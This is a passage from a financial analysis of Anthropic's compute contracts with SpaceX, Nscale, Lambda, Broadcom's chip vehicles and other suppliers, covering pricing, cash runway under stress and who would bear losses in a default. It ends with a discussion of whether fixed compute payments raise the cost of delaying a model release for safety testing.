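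But Nscale could run out of money during construction, before it has paid for most of the chips. Nvidia would then have to finish or sell the building without the profit that was supposed to justify the guarantee. Nvidia therefore has a strong reason not to sign the guarantee until Nscale also has lenders for the chips.

The main objection is that Nvidia's exposure grows as its customers weaken. In Texas, for example, Anthropic could stop paying Lambda in a slump. Lambda might then stop paying for the building, leaving Nvidia to pay Hut 8 for it, while Nvidia's shares in Lambda and Anthropic fell in value. Lambda's lenders might seize its chips and sell them cheaply, which would reduce demand for new ones. Nvidia might be able to afford each of these losses on its own, but they would probably come together, along with similar losses at other neoclouds.

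This objection is serious for the $170 billion as a whole, but weaker for any single deal with an Anthropic supplier. Nvidia would rarely have to pay the full amount of a guarantee, because sites with power have some value to other tenants. But it can't reduce its guarantees in a downturn, although it can cut its purchases or stop investing.

Neoclouds can't count on new support from Nvidia, either. Nscale warned investors that Nvidia doesn't have to give it priority for chips, good prices or early access to new products. When Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, investors expected the company to make deals more slowly. The Information reported that deals at Nscale and at Firmus, an Australian neocloud, depended on Nvidia continuing to make deals at the same pace. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, according to NPR, which may have eased that worry, but Nscale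 still had to raise the $30 billion.

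## Short-notice computing from SpaceX and the price of flexibility

Nscale's building for Anthropic should open in late 2027 at the earliest. In the meantime, Anthropic rents chips that are already running, many of them from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026 and rents out part of its data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. Of the suppliers Anthropic names, only SpaceX has agreements that either side can end on 90 days' notice.

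### From $45 billion to $120.5 billion

SpaceX had chips to spare partly because it struggled to connect Colossus 1, one of its Memphis sites, to its other data centers. The connection was too slow and the chips didn't match, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would use the whole site, with more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. By June the deal also included part of the newer Colossus II, bringing the total to about 325,000 GPUs.

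SpaceX disclosed the price in the filing for its own flotation. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026, according to the passage quoted by Willison (2026). The deal has grown a lot since then:

| Published | Monthly payment | Total | When either side can give 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and June, by SpaceX | $1.25 billion | Nearly $45 billion | After the first three months |
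| September, from a draft of Anthropic's filing | Not reported | Up to $84.5 billion | Not reported |
| October, by Anthropic | About $3.1 billion from December | Up to $120.5 billion | From January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |

The first total comes from Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), and the second from a Reuters report relayed in IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). They differ from the October figure because the companies kept adding and amending agreements until that month. Anthropic doesn't give a separate price for the second agreement. If the first still costs $1.25 billion a month, the second costs about $1.85 billion a month.

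Anthropic is obliged to pay far less than the maximum of $120.5 billion. If it gave notice as soon as it could, one agreement would end in April 2027 or on about 1 May, and the other between late May and late June. On that rough split of the price, it would owe SpaceX $15 billion to $19 billion from December onward, less than a sixth of the maximum.

SpaceX's accounts also suggest that customers haven't firmly committed to much of the reported value of its deals. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the cloud agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter included $14.1 billion of contracted sales, although the Anthropic deal alone was supposedly worth nearly $45 billion. The lower figure presumably excludes the months that customers could still cancel.

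Musk wrote in May that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's." SpaceX then relied on the exit clause when the US securities regulator asked why it hadn't published the contracts. It argued that its business couldn't be substantially dependent on a deal that either side could leave, and that it could easily rent the capacity to someone else. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared this argument with the October terms and found that the earliest date for giving notice had moved from about August 2026 to January 2027. Both companies had therefore given up some flexibility.

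### What the two companies' accounts show

Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 but doesn't name the provider. In the same quarter, SpaceX reported $5.03 billion of revenue, 34.5% of its total, from a computing customer it calls only "Customer B". Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, citing one person familiar with the matter. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to comment and SpaceX didn't respond.

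Bloomberg is very probably right. Customer B paid an average of $1.68 billion a month, between the June and October rates, as you would expect from Anthropic while SpaceX was still delivering the extra chips. But Anthropic's $5.0 billion and SpaceX's $5.03 billion may not cover the same payments. Anthropic may have had other short-term suppliers, and it may not count every payment to SpaceX as short-term. As Cape Fear Advisors point out, neither company's filing connects the two amounts.

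At full delivery, Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as its total compute bill in the third quarter. If Customer B is Anthropic, that is $4.3 billion more than it paid SpaceX in that quarter, and equal to one-fourth of its revenue at the time. Unless revenue keeps growing quickly or other compute costs fall, Anthropic's margins will shrink before the cheaper capacity arrives.

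SpaceX would also become more dependent on Anthropic. If its other revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, Anthropic would provide about half of the total, and SpaceX's June argument to the regulator would look much weaker. The next-largest customer, possibly several government agencies combined, provided 16.6% in the third quarter, according to 杨's *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3*.

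### The price of a megawatt for months or years

Anthropic doesn't say how much more it pays for short-term compute, but other suppliers' contracts give some idea. Cape Fear Advisors compared prices per megawatt-year, which is the use of one megawatt of computing capacity for a year. The table also includes Anthropic's six-year contracts with Nscale and Lambda.

| Length of commitment | Price per megawatt-year | Contracts | Where the price comes from |
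|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | About $40 million | CoreWeave's short contracts signed in the third quarter | Disclosed by CoreWeave |
| An initial period, then 90 days' notice | $22–50 million | SpaceX with Anthropic and Google | Estimated by the bank HSBC |
| 3 years | More than $20 million | IREN's recent contracts | Disclosed by IREN |
| 5 years | $18.2–18.7 million | IREN with Nvidia | Calculated from filings |
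| 5 years or more | $13.5 million | Average of Nscale's contracts | Calculated |
| 5 years | $9.7 million | IREN with Microsoft | Calculated from filings |
| 6 years | $16–17 million | Anthropic with Nscale and Lambda | Calculated from reported totals |

All of these prices are for working chips in a powered building, but the companies don't all measure power the same way. IREN counts only the power that reaches the computers, while others may include cooling and the rest of the site. By IREN's ratio of computer power to site power, Microsoft's $9.7 million falls to about $6.1 million if the whole site's power is counted. CoreWeave doesn't say which measure it uses. Its short contracts cost about four times as much as Microsoft's deal if it counts only computer power, and more than six times as much if it counts the whole site's power.

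The length of the commitment explains only part of that gap. Microsoft signed with IREN in November 2025, and prices have risen since. CoreWeave told investors that its prices rose by about 25% in July 2026 alone. The contracts also involve different chips, and the customers have different credit. In at least one case, a longer commitment brought no discount: CoreWeave renewed contracts for some older chips for three years at a price typical of one-year contracts.

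Still, suppliers have good reason to charge more for short contracts, because they may have to find a new customer in a weaker market when the contract ends. IREN's site for Microsoft costs $43 million to $45 million per megawatt to build and equip, and Microsoft will pay about $48 million per megawatt over five years. That leaves little for power, staff and interest, but IREN can count on the payments and borrow against them at about 7%, including fees. It pays 9% when it borrows to serve customers rated below investment grade. At $40 million per megawatt a year, a supplier on a short contract could recover the same building and equipment cost in a little over a year, before running costs.

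HSBC's range for SpaceX is too wide to be much use in estimating Anthropic's price, but a rough calculation narrows it. If all 325,000 GPUs in the June deal used as much power as those at Colossus 1, they would need about 440 MW, and $15 billion a year would be about $34 million per megawatt per year. The true price is probably somewhat lower, since the newer chips at Colossus II use more power. Even so, it is about twice what Anthropic has agreed to pay Nscale and Lambda.

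At that ratio, Anthropic could have bought the third quarter's $5.0 billion of short-term compute for about $2.4 billion under long contracts. The $2.6 billion premium would be more than four times Anthropic's operating loss that quarter. The premium might be higher because Nscale is to supply newer chips, which should deliver more computing per megawatt.

### When it pays to keep the right to leave

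Suppose Anthropic can rent a megawatt for $34 million a year and leave at short notice, or commit to six years at $16.5 million a year. The six-year contract costs $99 million whether or not Anthropic uses the chips. The flexible contract costs less in total if Anthropic leaves within about two years and eleven months.

The long contract is the better deal if Anthropic is fairly sure it will need the chips for at least three years. If demand might fall after a year, the expensive contract is safer, since Anthropic would pay $34 million for that year and avoid another five years of bills. A customer without a long contract can also switch to a lower price if compute becomes cheap in 2028, but may have to pay more if it stays scarce.

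In practice, Anthropic didn't have this choice in the summer of 2026. Its long contracts were mostly for chips or buildings that weren't ready, while SpaceX already had chips running. Much of the premium therefore paid for immediate access to compute, which also came with the right to leave.

That right becomes valuable in 2027. Anthropic says Anthropic Direct will let it replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. Cape Fear Advisors expect SpaceX to be the first supplier Anthropic drops, which makes sense because its compute is expensive and easy to cancel. The long-term capacity will save Anthropic money if demand holds up, but Anthropic mostly can't cancel it, so it will have less room to cut spending if demand weakens.

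### If SpaceX leaves first

SpaceX has the same right to cancel. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that if compute became scarcer, SpaceX could cancel the agreements and offer new ones at two to three times the price, which Anthropic would have little choice but to accept. Musk replied that the clause could also hurt SpaceX, which would earn less if compute became plentiful and cheap, according to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026).

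Palihapitiya assumed that newly elected Democratic governors would slow data-center construction. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had campaigned for a pause in approvals. Any resulting shortage would take time to develop, since a slowdown would mostly affect sites that companies haven't started building.

A doubling of the price is plausible, though. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's June terms came to about $5.27 per GPU-hour, while Google pays SpaceX about $11.46 with a similar right to leave, although Google may be getting better chips. If SpaceX doubled Anthropic's price, Anthropic would pay an extra $3.1 billion a month, or $18.6 billion over six months. It has the cash, but would probably return to an operating loss.

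Losing the chips would be worse. If most of the $5.0 billion went to SpaceX at twice the long-term price, SpaceX provided roughly a third of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter, and its share should be higher by December. Anthropic would have 90 days to replace this capacity, which normally takes 12 to 18 months to get. Some long-term supply will arrive in 2027, including AMD's chips and the first deliveries from Broadcom's second vehicle, but suppliers such as Nscale and Lambda will probably deliver too little before October 2027 to fill the gap. Anthropic would probably have to limit customers' use of Claude, slow its research or pay whatever other suppliers charged at short notice.

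SpaceX has its own uses for the chips. It trains Grok at Colossus II, and in the second quarter it agreed to buy the maker of Cursor, a coding tool that competes with Claude Code. After reports that Anthropic might leave in mid-2027, Musk said SpaceX would be happy to take the capacity back but that the opposite might happen, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

Colossus 1 is probably less at risk, because SpaceX had trouble using it alongside its other sites. SpaceX had about 1.7 GW of capacity at the end of September, and Musk expected 2.5 to 3 GW by the end of the year. With that much new supply, SpaceX also has less need to take chips back from a customer that may soon provide half its revenue, and it seems more likely to raise the price instead.

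### How SpaceX pays for its data centers

SpaceX spent $18.4 billion on capital investments in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice its revenue of $7.8 billion, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). That spending includes rockets and satellites as well as data centers. Revenue couldn't have covered it, so SpaceX must have relied on money from shareholders and lenders.

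In October Musk said SpaceX had raised $40 billion to buy GPUs arriving in 2027. Most of it is callable debt, which SpaceX can repay early (Stanciuc, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceX has raised $40bn in debt*). *SpaceX lands $40 billion GPU lease* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) describes the deal as a finance lease with an entity managed by Apollo, the investment firm behind Broadcom's June vehicle. By late November the reported amount was $44 billion, with Goldman Sachs and BlackRock also involved (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing*). This is probably the same financing at a larger size, so the two amounts shouldn't be added.

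None of this money seems to pay for the chips Anthropic uses now. SpaceX should finish delivering Anthropic's capacity in December 2026, before the newly financed GPUs arrive.

The loan is also secured differently from IREN's. A contract that Anthropic could leave in 90 days wouldn't give lenders much protection, so they have to rely more on SpaceX itself. *SpaceX secures $40B in financing for GPUs* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Musk credited the loan to revenue from rocket launches and Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Musk also claimed that debt markets had almost closed to companies that depend on AI data centers. That was an exaggeration, and it favored SpaceX, which competes with the neoclouds. Broadcom announced its $63 billion vehicle for Anthropic the next day, and TeraWulf was preparing to sell about $5 billion of bonds in December, though both had help from a stronger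 company.

SpaceX will still owe its lenders if Anthropic leaves. The terms of the debt aren't public, but if SpaceX repaid $40 billion in equal installments over five years at 7%, it would pay about $9.8 billion a year. At the full rate, Anthropic will pay SpaceX that much in a little over three months. Musk has said SpaceX is getting $50 billion of annual revenue from a $35 billion investment. Anthropic's $3.1 billion a month and Google's roughly $920 million come to about $48 billion a year, so nearly all of that revenue may come from two customers that can leave on 90 days' notice.

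## Who loses if demand falls or lenders withdraw

Most of Anthropic's suppliers, like SpaceX, have debts of their own, and two different events could hurt them. If demand falls, Anthropic's revenue could stop growing while its bills rise, until it can't pay. The losses would fall mainly on investors and guarantors who have already committed money. Lenders could also withdraw while Anthropic has plenty of cash, leaving suppliers unable to borrow what they need to build. That would mainly hurt Anthropic, which would lose computing it was counting on.

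### How long Anthropic's cash would last

A simple stress case gives an idea of when a missed payment might come. It assumes that:

- revenue stays at the third-quarter pace, or $67.8 billion a year;
- staff and other cash costs stay at $18.5 billion a year;
- payments follow the 10 November schedule that EconoTimes reported, spread evenly within each period, and continue at the same rate in 2031;
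- Anthropic starts with $249.5 billion, earns no interest, and doesn't borrow or sell more shares.

| Period | Revenue after other costs | Commitments due | Cash at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $49.3 billion | $70.7 billion | $228.1 billion |
| October 2027 to September 2028 | $49.3 billion | $117.2 billion | $160.2 billion |
| October 2028 to September 2029 | $49.3 billion | $117.2 billion | $92.3 billion |
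| October 2029 to September 2030 | $49.3 billion | $117.2 billion | $24.4 billion |
| October to December 2030 | $12.3 billion | $29.3 billion | $7.4 billion |

Anthropic would run out of money in about February 2031, after four years and four months. That date depends on the size of the bill assumed for 2031. If revenue stayed flat, Anthropic could pay the average bill after 2030, about $30 billion a year, but the early years will probably cost far more.

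Other assumptions bring the date forward:

| Change to the stress case | When the cash runs out |
|---|---|
| None | February 2031 |
| Anthropic keeps all its SpaceX chips until May 2029 | December 2029 |
| Revenue falls by 20% at once and stays there | May 2030 |
| Revenue falls by half at once and stays there | August 2029 |

Anthropic could avoid the outcome in the SpaceX row, because it can leave that deal on 90 days' notice and surely would if it had chips it didn't need. The outcome in the row for a 50% fall is more worrying, but even then Anthropic could pay its bills for nearly three years, long enough to cut costs and renegotiate.

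Anthropic could also borrow. Its $14.8 billion of credit arrangements, Broadcom's agreement to accept notes in place of up to $42 billion of rent, and Amazon's $15 billion facility total about $72 billion. That would cover the yearly shortfall of $67.9 billion for about 13 months if Anthropic could use all of it. But the notes can cover only the rent on one lease, and Amazon's facility expires around May 2029. Interest on the cash, at an illustrative 4%, would add roughly $25 billion by the end of 2030.

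The stress case leaves out the third-quarter net loss because nearly all of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar items, which used no cash. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) incorrectly attributes the loss largely to computing.

The commitments are still growing. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, called Anthropic a thriving business "with a $441 billion asterisk", presumably referring to the amount due by the end of 2030 in the October filing. Anthropic put that amount at about $448 billion a week later and $451.6 billion on 10 November.

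Flat revenue is a deliberately harsh assumption for a company whose sales rose 47% in a quarter. Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. If its other costs didn't rise, Anthropic would need about $136 billion of revenue a year to stop drawing on its cash in October 2027. That is twice the third-quarter pace, and Anthropic would reach it by the end of 2027 if revenue grew 15% a quarter.

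### Where a missed payment would land

Anthropic's shareholders would lose money long before any supplier went unpaid. The share price would probably fall as soon as investors stopped expecting growth, and Anthropic could then sell more shares to pay its bills. Raising $68 billion to cover one year's shortfall would increase the number of shares by less than 5% at $83 a share, or by about 19% at $20.

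Amazon and Google are among those shareholders. If the shares fell to half the flotation price, Amazon's holding would lose about $145 billion, more than the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend with it. Both companies therefore have good reason to accept late payment rather than push Anthropic into bankruptcy. A chip vehicle is less able to accept late payment, because it needs the rent to pay its own lenders.

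In a US bankruptcy, Anthropic could drop contracts it no longer wanted. The supplier would get a claim for damages, which normally ranks alongside other unsecured debts. The law limits a landlord's claim for future rent on a building to one year's rent or 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, up to three years. Chip leases have no such limit. TeraWulf expects about $19 billion from its Kentucky lease but could claim only about $2.2 billion of future rent if Anthropic dropped it soon after moving in. The limit generally doesn't reduce what a solvent guarantor owes, so a landlord's lenders have an extra reason to want Google's backstop.

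If Broadcom has the June chip vehicle's racks sold after a default, the money goes first to the holders of the senior A1 and A2 notes, and Broadcom then covers their remaining loss, up to $29 billion, according to Epoch AI. The B noteholders get only what is left.

Suppose Anthropic defaulted while the full $34.5 billion was outstanding. If the racks sold for $32 billion, the senior lenders would get their $30 billion back, the B noteholders would lose $2.5 billion of their $4.5 billion, and Broadcom would pay nothing. If the racks sold for $20 billion, the B noteholders would lose everything and Broadcom, as guarantor, would pay $10 billion. Broadcom therefore loses money on a sale only after the B noteholders have lost all of theirs. Quartz reports that the vehicle bought the chips partly with equity, so its owner ranks behind them all. The B noteholders might avoid a loss if Broadcom took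 over the lease and paid the full rent.

Lenders' losses depend as much on when a default happens as on their rank. The lenders are releasing the June money in about 16 stages, with around $24 billion due to be released by summer 2027, so an early default would put less than the full debt at risk. If Anthropic's cash lasted until February 2031, the typical June lease would be about four years old, and with level payments at 6% interest, only about 22% of the debt would remain. Lenders to vehicles that buy chips in 2029 or 2030 would then have far more to lose.

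At Lake Mariner, the New York campus where Fluidstack is the tenant, a missed payment by Anthropic would affect Fluidstack first. If Fluidstack then failed to pay its rent, Google could pay what was missing and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes toward the project's debt. TeraWulf would prefer the first option, because a termination payment might leave it with little debt but no tenant.

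In Kentucky, Google's backstop may apply for only part of the lease term. Outside that period, TeraWulf's shareholders would lose first and the bondholders next. If the planned bonds run for five years, they would fall due in 2031, just as Anthropic would run out of money in the stress case.

The table gives the likely order in each arrangement, after Anthropic's own shareholders.

| Arrangement | Loses first | Loses next | Loses last |
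|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Amazon and Microsoft cloud contracts | The cloud company | | |
| SpaceX | SpaceX's shareholders | SpaceX's lenders | |
| June chip vehicle | The vehicle's owner | B noteholders, then Broadcom | A1 and A2 noteholders |
| October chip vehicle | The owner, if it has put in equity | Second-lien lenders, then Broadcom | First-lien lenders |
| Lake Mariner | Fluidstack | Google, then TeraWulf | Bondholders |
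| Kentucky, while Google's backstop applies | Google | TeraWulf | Bondholders |
| CoreWeave | CoreWeave's shareholders | CoreWeave's lenders | |
| Lambda in Texas | Lambda's shareholders, including Nvidia | Lambda's chip lenders, and Nvidia as leaseholder | Hut 8's bondholders |
| Nscale | Nscale's shareholders and convertible noteholders | Nvidia, if it signs the guarantee | Lenders to the project |

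The table lists no outside guarantor for the big cloud companies because they finance much of this capacity themselves and keep the chips if Anthropic stops paying. Microsoft would be worse off where it rents chips from others, because it would still owe those suppliers.

SpaceX could lose Anthropic, its largest customer, without anyone defaulting. Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice, and would owe about $9.3 billion for that period at the full rate and nothing afterward. In a slump, suppliers with flexible contracts would therefore lose revenue years before those with firm ones.

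Some of this order is inference, because important terms aren't public. Rijo explains that US rules let companies black out contract details they treat as confidential and consider immaterial. Anthropic did so with chip prices and its suppliers' funding targets. Broadcom didn't name the owner when it announced the October vehicle. The reported $6.8 billion CoreWeave deal appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of its filings with the US securities regulator, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Outsiders can't check when Anthropic has to pay CoreWeave or what happens if it doesn't.

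### When suppliers can't borrow

Anthropic warned investors on 2 November that if its suppliers lost their outside financing, "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" (quoted by Cape Fear Advisors).

If lenders hesitate but eventually agree, the most likely result is delay. A neocloud usually can't order chips until it can pay for them, so a loan that closes six months late can delay delivery by six months, or longer if other buyers have taken the neocloud's place in the queue.

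Repricing becomes likely when interest rates rise too high for the original contract price to cover a supplier's costs. If Nscale borrowed its full $30 billion over six years at 12%, its debt payments would use all but about $0.1 billion of Anthropic's average annual payment. Nscale would then have to ask Anthropic for a higher price or find cheaper financing.

A supplier might also build only the data halls it could finance, which would reduce Anthropic's capacity without ending the contract. Or the contract could lapse, as nearly all of Lambda's would if Lambda didn't secure its building.

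Lenders can withdraw more easily from some deals than from others. They have already provided or promised the money for the June vehicle, the five Fluidstack sites that Epoch AI counted and Hut 8's Texas building. With the $63 billion vehicle that Broadcom announced in October, these total about $117 billion. Nscale still needs at least $30 billion, TeraWulf is preparing to sell about $5 billion of bonds, and Lambda may need around $12 billion for chips, which adds up to about $47 billion. The extra TPUs due from 2028 could require another $103 billion to $123 billion if suppliers finance them the same way, though some of that may overlap with the October vehicle.

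A credit squeeze in early 2027 would probably have little effect on the capacity Anthropic expects that year, but it would do much more damage from 2028 onward.

Anthropic would lose revenue as well as computing capacity. At the third-quarter ratio of $1.72 of revenue for each dollar spent on compute, the Nscale and Lambda contracts together could support about $23 billion of sales a year, a third of the current annual rate. Renting replacement chips at short notice might cost about twice as much, if any were available.

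SpaceX would gain bargaining power. From January 2027, either SpaceX or Anthropic can give notice on one of their agreements, about nine months before most of the payments under Anthropic's conditional contracts are expected to begin. Cape Fear Advisors note that if lenders have withdrawn, the SpaceX capacity is the part that would remain.

A credit squeeze would at least reduce Anthropic's bills. If the Nscale and Lambda contracts were due to start in January 2028 and both failed, Anthropic would owe about $40 billion less by the end of 2030. In the stress case, that would make its cash last about seven months longer. Existing lenders might also benefit, because old chips should keep more of their value when few companies can finance new ones. A fall in demand, by contrast, would make old chips harder to rent out.

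That comfort disappears if demand falls and lenders withdraw at the same time, which could easily happen. Lenders would have good reason to pull back after a quarter or two of falling sales at Anthropic. Suppliers halfway through construction would then need money when Anthropic, their main customer, looked least able to pay.

### Credit in autumn 2026

In *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips*, published in Semafor on 15 October, Hoffman (2026) wrote that "fear and exasperation" was growing noticeably among the lenders behind the AI boom. Ten days later, in his post about debt markets closing to companies that depend on AI data centers, Musk predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds.

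Loan prices are stronger evidence for the nervousness than for Musk's view. CoreWeave's borrowing costs rose during 2026, but investors still ordered almost twice as much of its November loan as it was selling, so loans were still available but more expensive.

TeraWulf's bonds also suggest that investors are not fleeing AI data centers, although Google's backstop helps. The bonds pay 7.75% but yield about 7%, so they trade above face value, at roughly $102 for each $100 if they have four years left.

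Nscale's postponed initial public offering is the closest any of Anthropic's suppliers has come to a failed deal. Nscale also had construction problems, so the postponement is weak evidence about the market as a whole.

The broadest official warning came on 26 November, when the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The report said the financing's rapid growth was tying more parts of the financial system together and making trouble in one part more likely to spread to others.

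According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), a Dow Jones report, the Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds sold by investment-grade companies. Including chip makers and data-center operators, the total exceeds what the British government borrows. The Bank puts the large cloud companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion.

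The Bank also expects AI companies to need even more money in 2027, including from riskier parts of the credit market. Its concern about off-balance-sheet deals applies to Anthropic, because Broadcom's reported debt excludes guarantees that could reach $72.5 billion and Anthropic's own reported debt excludes most of its $900.9 billion of commitments.

Some of the rise in borrowing costs has little to do with the quality of AI loans. Government bond yields were near two-decade highs in several advanced economies, partly because of an energy shock from conflict in the Middle East. The Bank thinks AI investment may also be pushing up interest rates by adding to global demand for capital. In either case, a neocloud that has yet to borrow will pay more interest, even if lenders consider it no riskier than before.

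The warning is about what could happen in a severe shock. The Bank reported limited spillovers so far, even though markets had just fallen sharply. In the week of 16 November, companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion of market value, and hedge funds made some of the moves worse by cutting their borrowing. Prices then partly recovered.

Anthropic priced its own flotation above the marketed range that same week, which is strong evidence that it could raise money in a falling market. It is weaker evidence that Nscale or TeraWulf could, because Anthropic's shareholders gain if the company succeeds, while lenders to its suppliers can at best be repaid with interest.

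### Epoch AI's case that financing isn't the limit

The research group Epoch AI concluded in August 2026, contrary to Hoffman's headline, that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing for the leading AI developers. Its example was Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced its $50 billion plan in November 2025. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the build-out: $34.5 billion for the June chip vehicle and about $15.2 billion for data centers that Fluidstack leases.

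| Site | Developer | Power for computers | Debt | Debt per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |
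| **Total** | | **1,428 MW** | **$15.18 billion** | **$10.6 million** |

Much of this money was arranged in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged, so Epoch AI treats it as a good test of whether lenders will lend against future growth. A long lease gave lenders the predictable income they wanted. But they had little evidence about how Anthropic would cope with a bad year, so Broadcom and Google took on part of the risk. Broadcom's platform with Apollo and Blackstone could then repeat the June deal for more than 20 GW of chips, and later deals should get cheaper as lenders see the early ones repaid.

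Epoch AI emphasizes the B notes because investors bought $4.5 billion of them without Broadcom's protection. It also argues that Broadcom's guarantee is worth at most the 2.75-point difference between the B and A2 notes, since some of that difference reflects the B notes' lower rank. On this view, Broadcom made the loan larger and cheaper, but Anthropic could have borrowed some money without the guarantee.

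The October vehicle is the best evidence for Epoch AI's view. About $19.5 billion of its debt lacks Broadcom's support, compared with $4.5 billion in June, which suggests that investors had become willing to take much more risk directly on Anthropic. But Blackstone is providing all the committed second-lien money, so the increase may reflect its confidence more than the market's.

In September, TNW's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips* reported that Broadcom would guarantee part of the senior debt. In October, Broadcom's support equaled the entire first-lien debt. Lenders may have demanded more protection than Broadcom first intended to offer, or the earlier report may have described the plan imprecisely.

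The argument depends on established companies being willing to back part of the risk, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Nscale, which has no signed guarantee and is still short of $30 billion, shows what can happen without that backing. Its short track record must have hurt too, but a long-term promise from Anthropic hasn't been enough on its own.

A count of closed deals also excludes deals that failed to close. Epoch AI expects a record of repayment to reassure lenders, but that record barely exists yet because the first racks only began arriving in mid-2026.

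The people who have to raise the money tend to be less relaxed. The Information's account of a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda called capital, not compute, the main bottleneck. It cited Jensen Huang's estimate that 1 GW can cost as much as $50 billion, and a possible total of nearly $7 trillion by 2030. Neoclouds have an interest in saying that money is scarce, because they want more of it, but they also pay the highest rates to borrow. Both views can be right, because money was plentiful in 2026 for projects backed by Broadcom, Google or Nvidia and much scarcer for everyone else.

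The amount of financing needed is a harder problem for Epoch AI's conclusion. The chips for 20 GW could cost about $280 billion a year from mid-2026 to the end of 2028. That is nearly as much as the Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies together to raise from AI-related bonds in 2026. Lenders have never financed anything close to that much for companies with Anthropic's or OpenAI's credit.

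In November, Josh You of Epoch AI put Anthropic's compute spending at close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023 (*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). If that spending kept quadrupling annually, it would reach about $100 billion in the year to September 2027 and $400 billion in the year after. Anthropic has committed to spend $70.7 billion and about $117 billion in those years, which would cover most of the first total but less than a third of the second. Suppliers would have to raise the money for the rest.

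The evidence mostly supports Epoch AI's claim, which covers only the near term. The financing for much of the capacity due in 2027 is in place, and the October deal went ahead despite the warnings. The claim is much less secure for 2028, when Anthropic is counting on suppliers that haven't borrowed the money yet.

Anthropic could step in for some of them with prepayments or loans. Providing the whole $30 billion that Nscale needs would take about 12% of Anthropic's cash after the flotation. In the stress case, the same sum would cover Anthropic's cash shortfall for more than five months, although Anthropic would recover some of it through lower bills later.

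## Whether fixed payments make it harder to delay a model

In December 2025, before Anthropic had signed most of its computing contracts, Dario Amodei warned that the company might not earn enough to pay for excess computing. The interviewer in Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential* raised the opposite worry, that Anthropic buys too little computing for a company whose chief executive expects "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years.

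Amodei was talking about bankruptcy, but fixed payments could also affect safety. If Anthropic owes its suppliers the same amount whether or not it uses their chips, it may feel pressure to keep training and selling models when waiting would be wiser.

Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026) argued in June that every new lease makes it harder for the whole industry to slow down together. Companies want to keep expensive chips busy, and a slowdown could upset lenders' assumptions about repayment. Amodei had just repeated his call for governments to have the power to block AI systems they judge too dangerous, a position he also set out in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. That same week, Broadcom and its partners announced the $35 billion vehicle that buys chips for Anthropic. Tech Times didn't attribute the contrast to simple hypocrisy, arguing that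 a company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers without stopping its rivals.

A pause in training wouldn't by itself interrupt repayments to lenders, because Anthropic has to pay its rent even if the chips sit idle. Lenders would worry only if they expected the pause to hurt Anthropic's sales so much that it couldn't pay the rent.

### What a fixed bill changes

Suppose an AI developer would earn $10 billion in a quarter if it released a model on time, and $9 billion if it waited for more safety tests. Its computing bill is $6 billion either way, so waiting costs it $1 billion. If it could return $0.5 billion of computing while it waited, the delay would cost $0.5 billion. A fixed contract therefore makes a delay more expensive by the value of the capacity that the developer can't return or put to other use.

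The rest of the bill doesn't affect this choice. Even if the fixed bill were $60 billion, waiting would still cost $1 billion. The size of the bill does matter if the developer is short of cash, because losing another $1 billion could mean missing a payment. It could also matter if investors punish the developer for any quarter that falls short of their expectations.

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is the main exception, but leaving requires 90 days' notice, so it would save money only in a long pause, not a six-week one.

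### The November training delay

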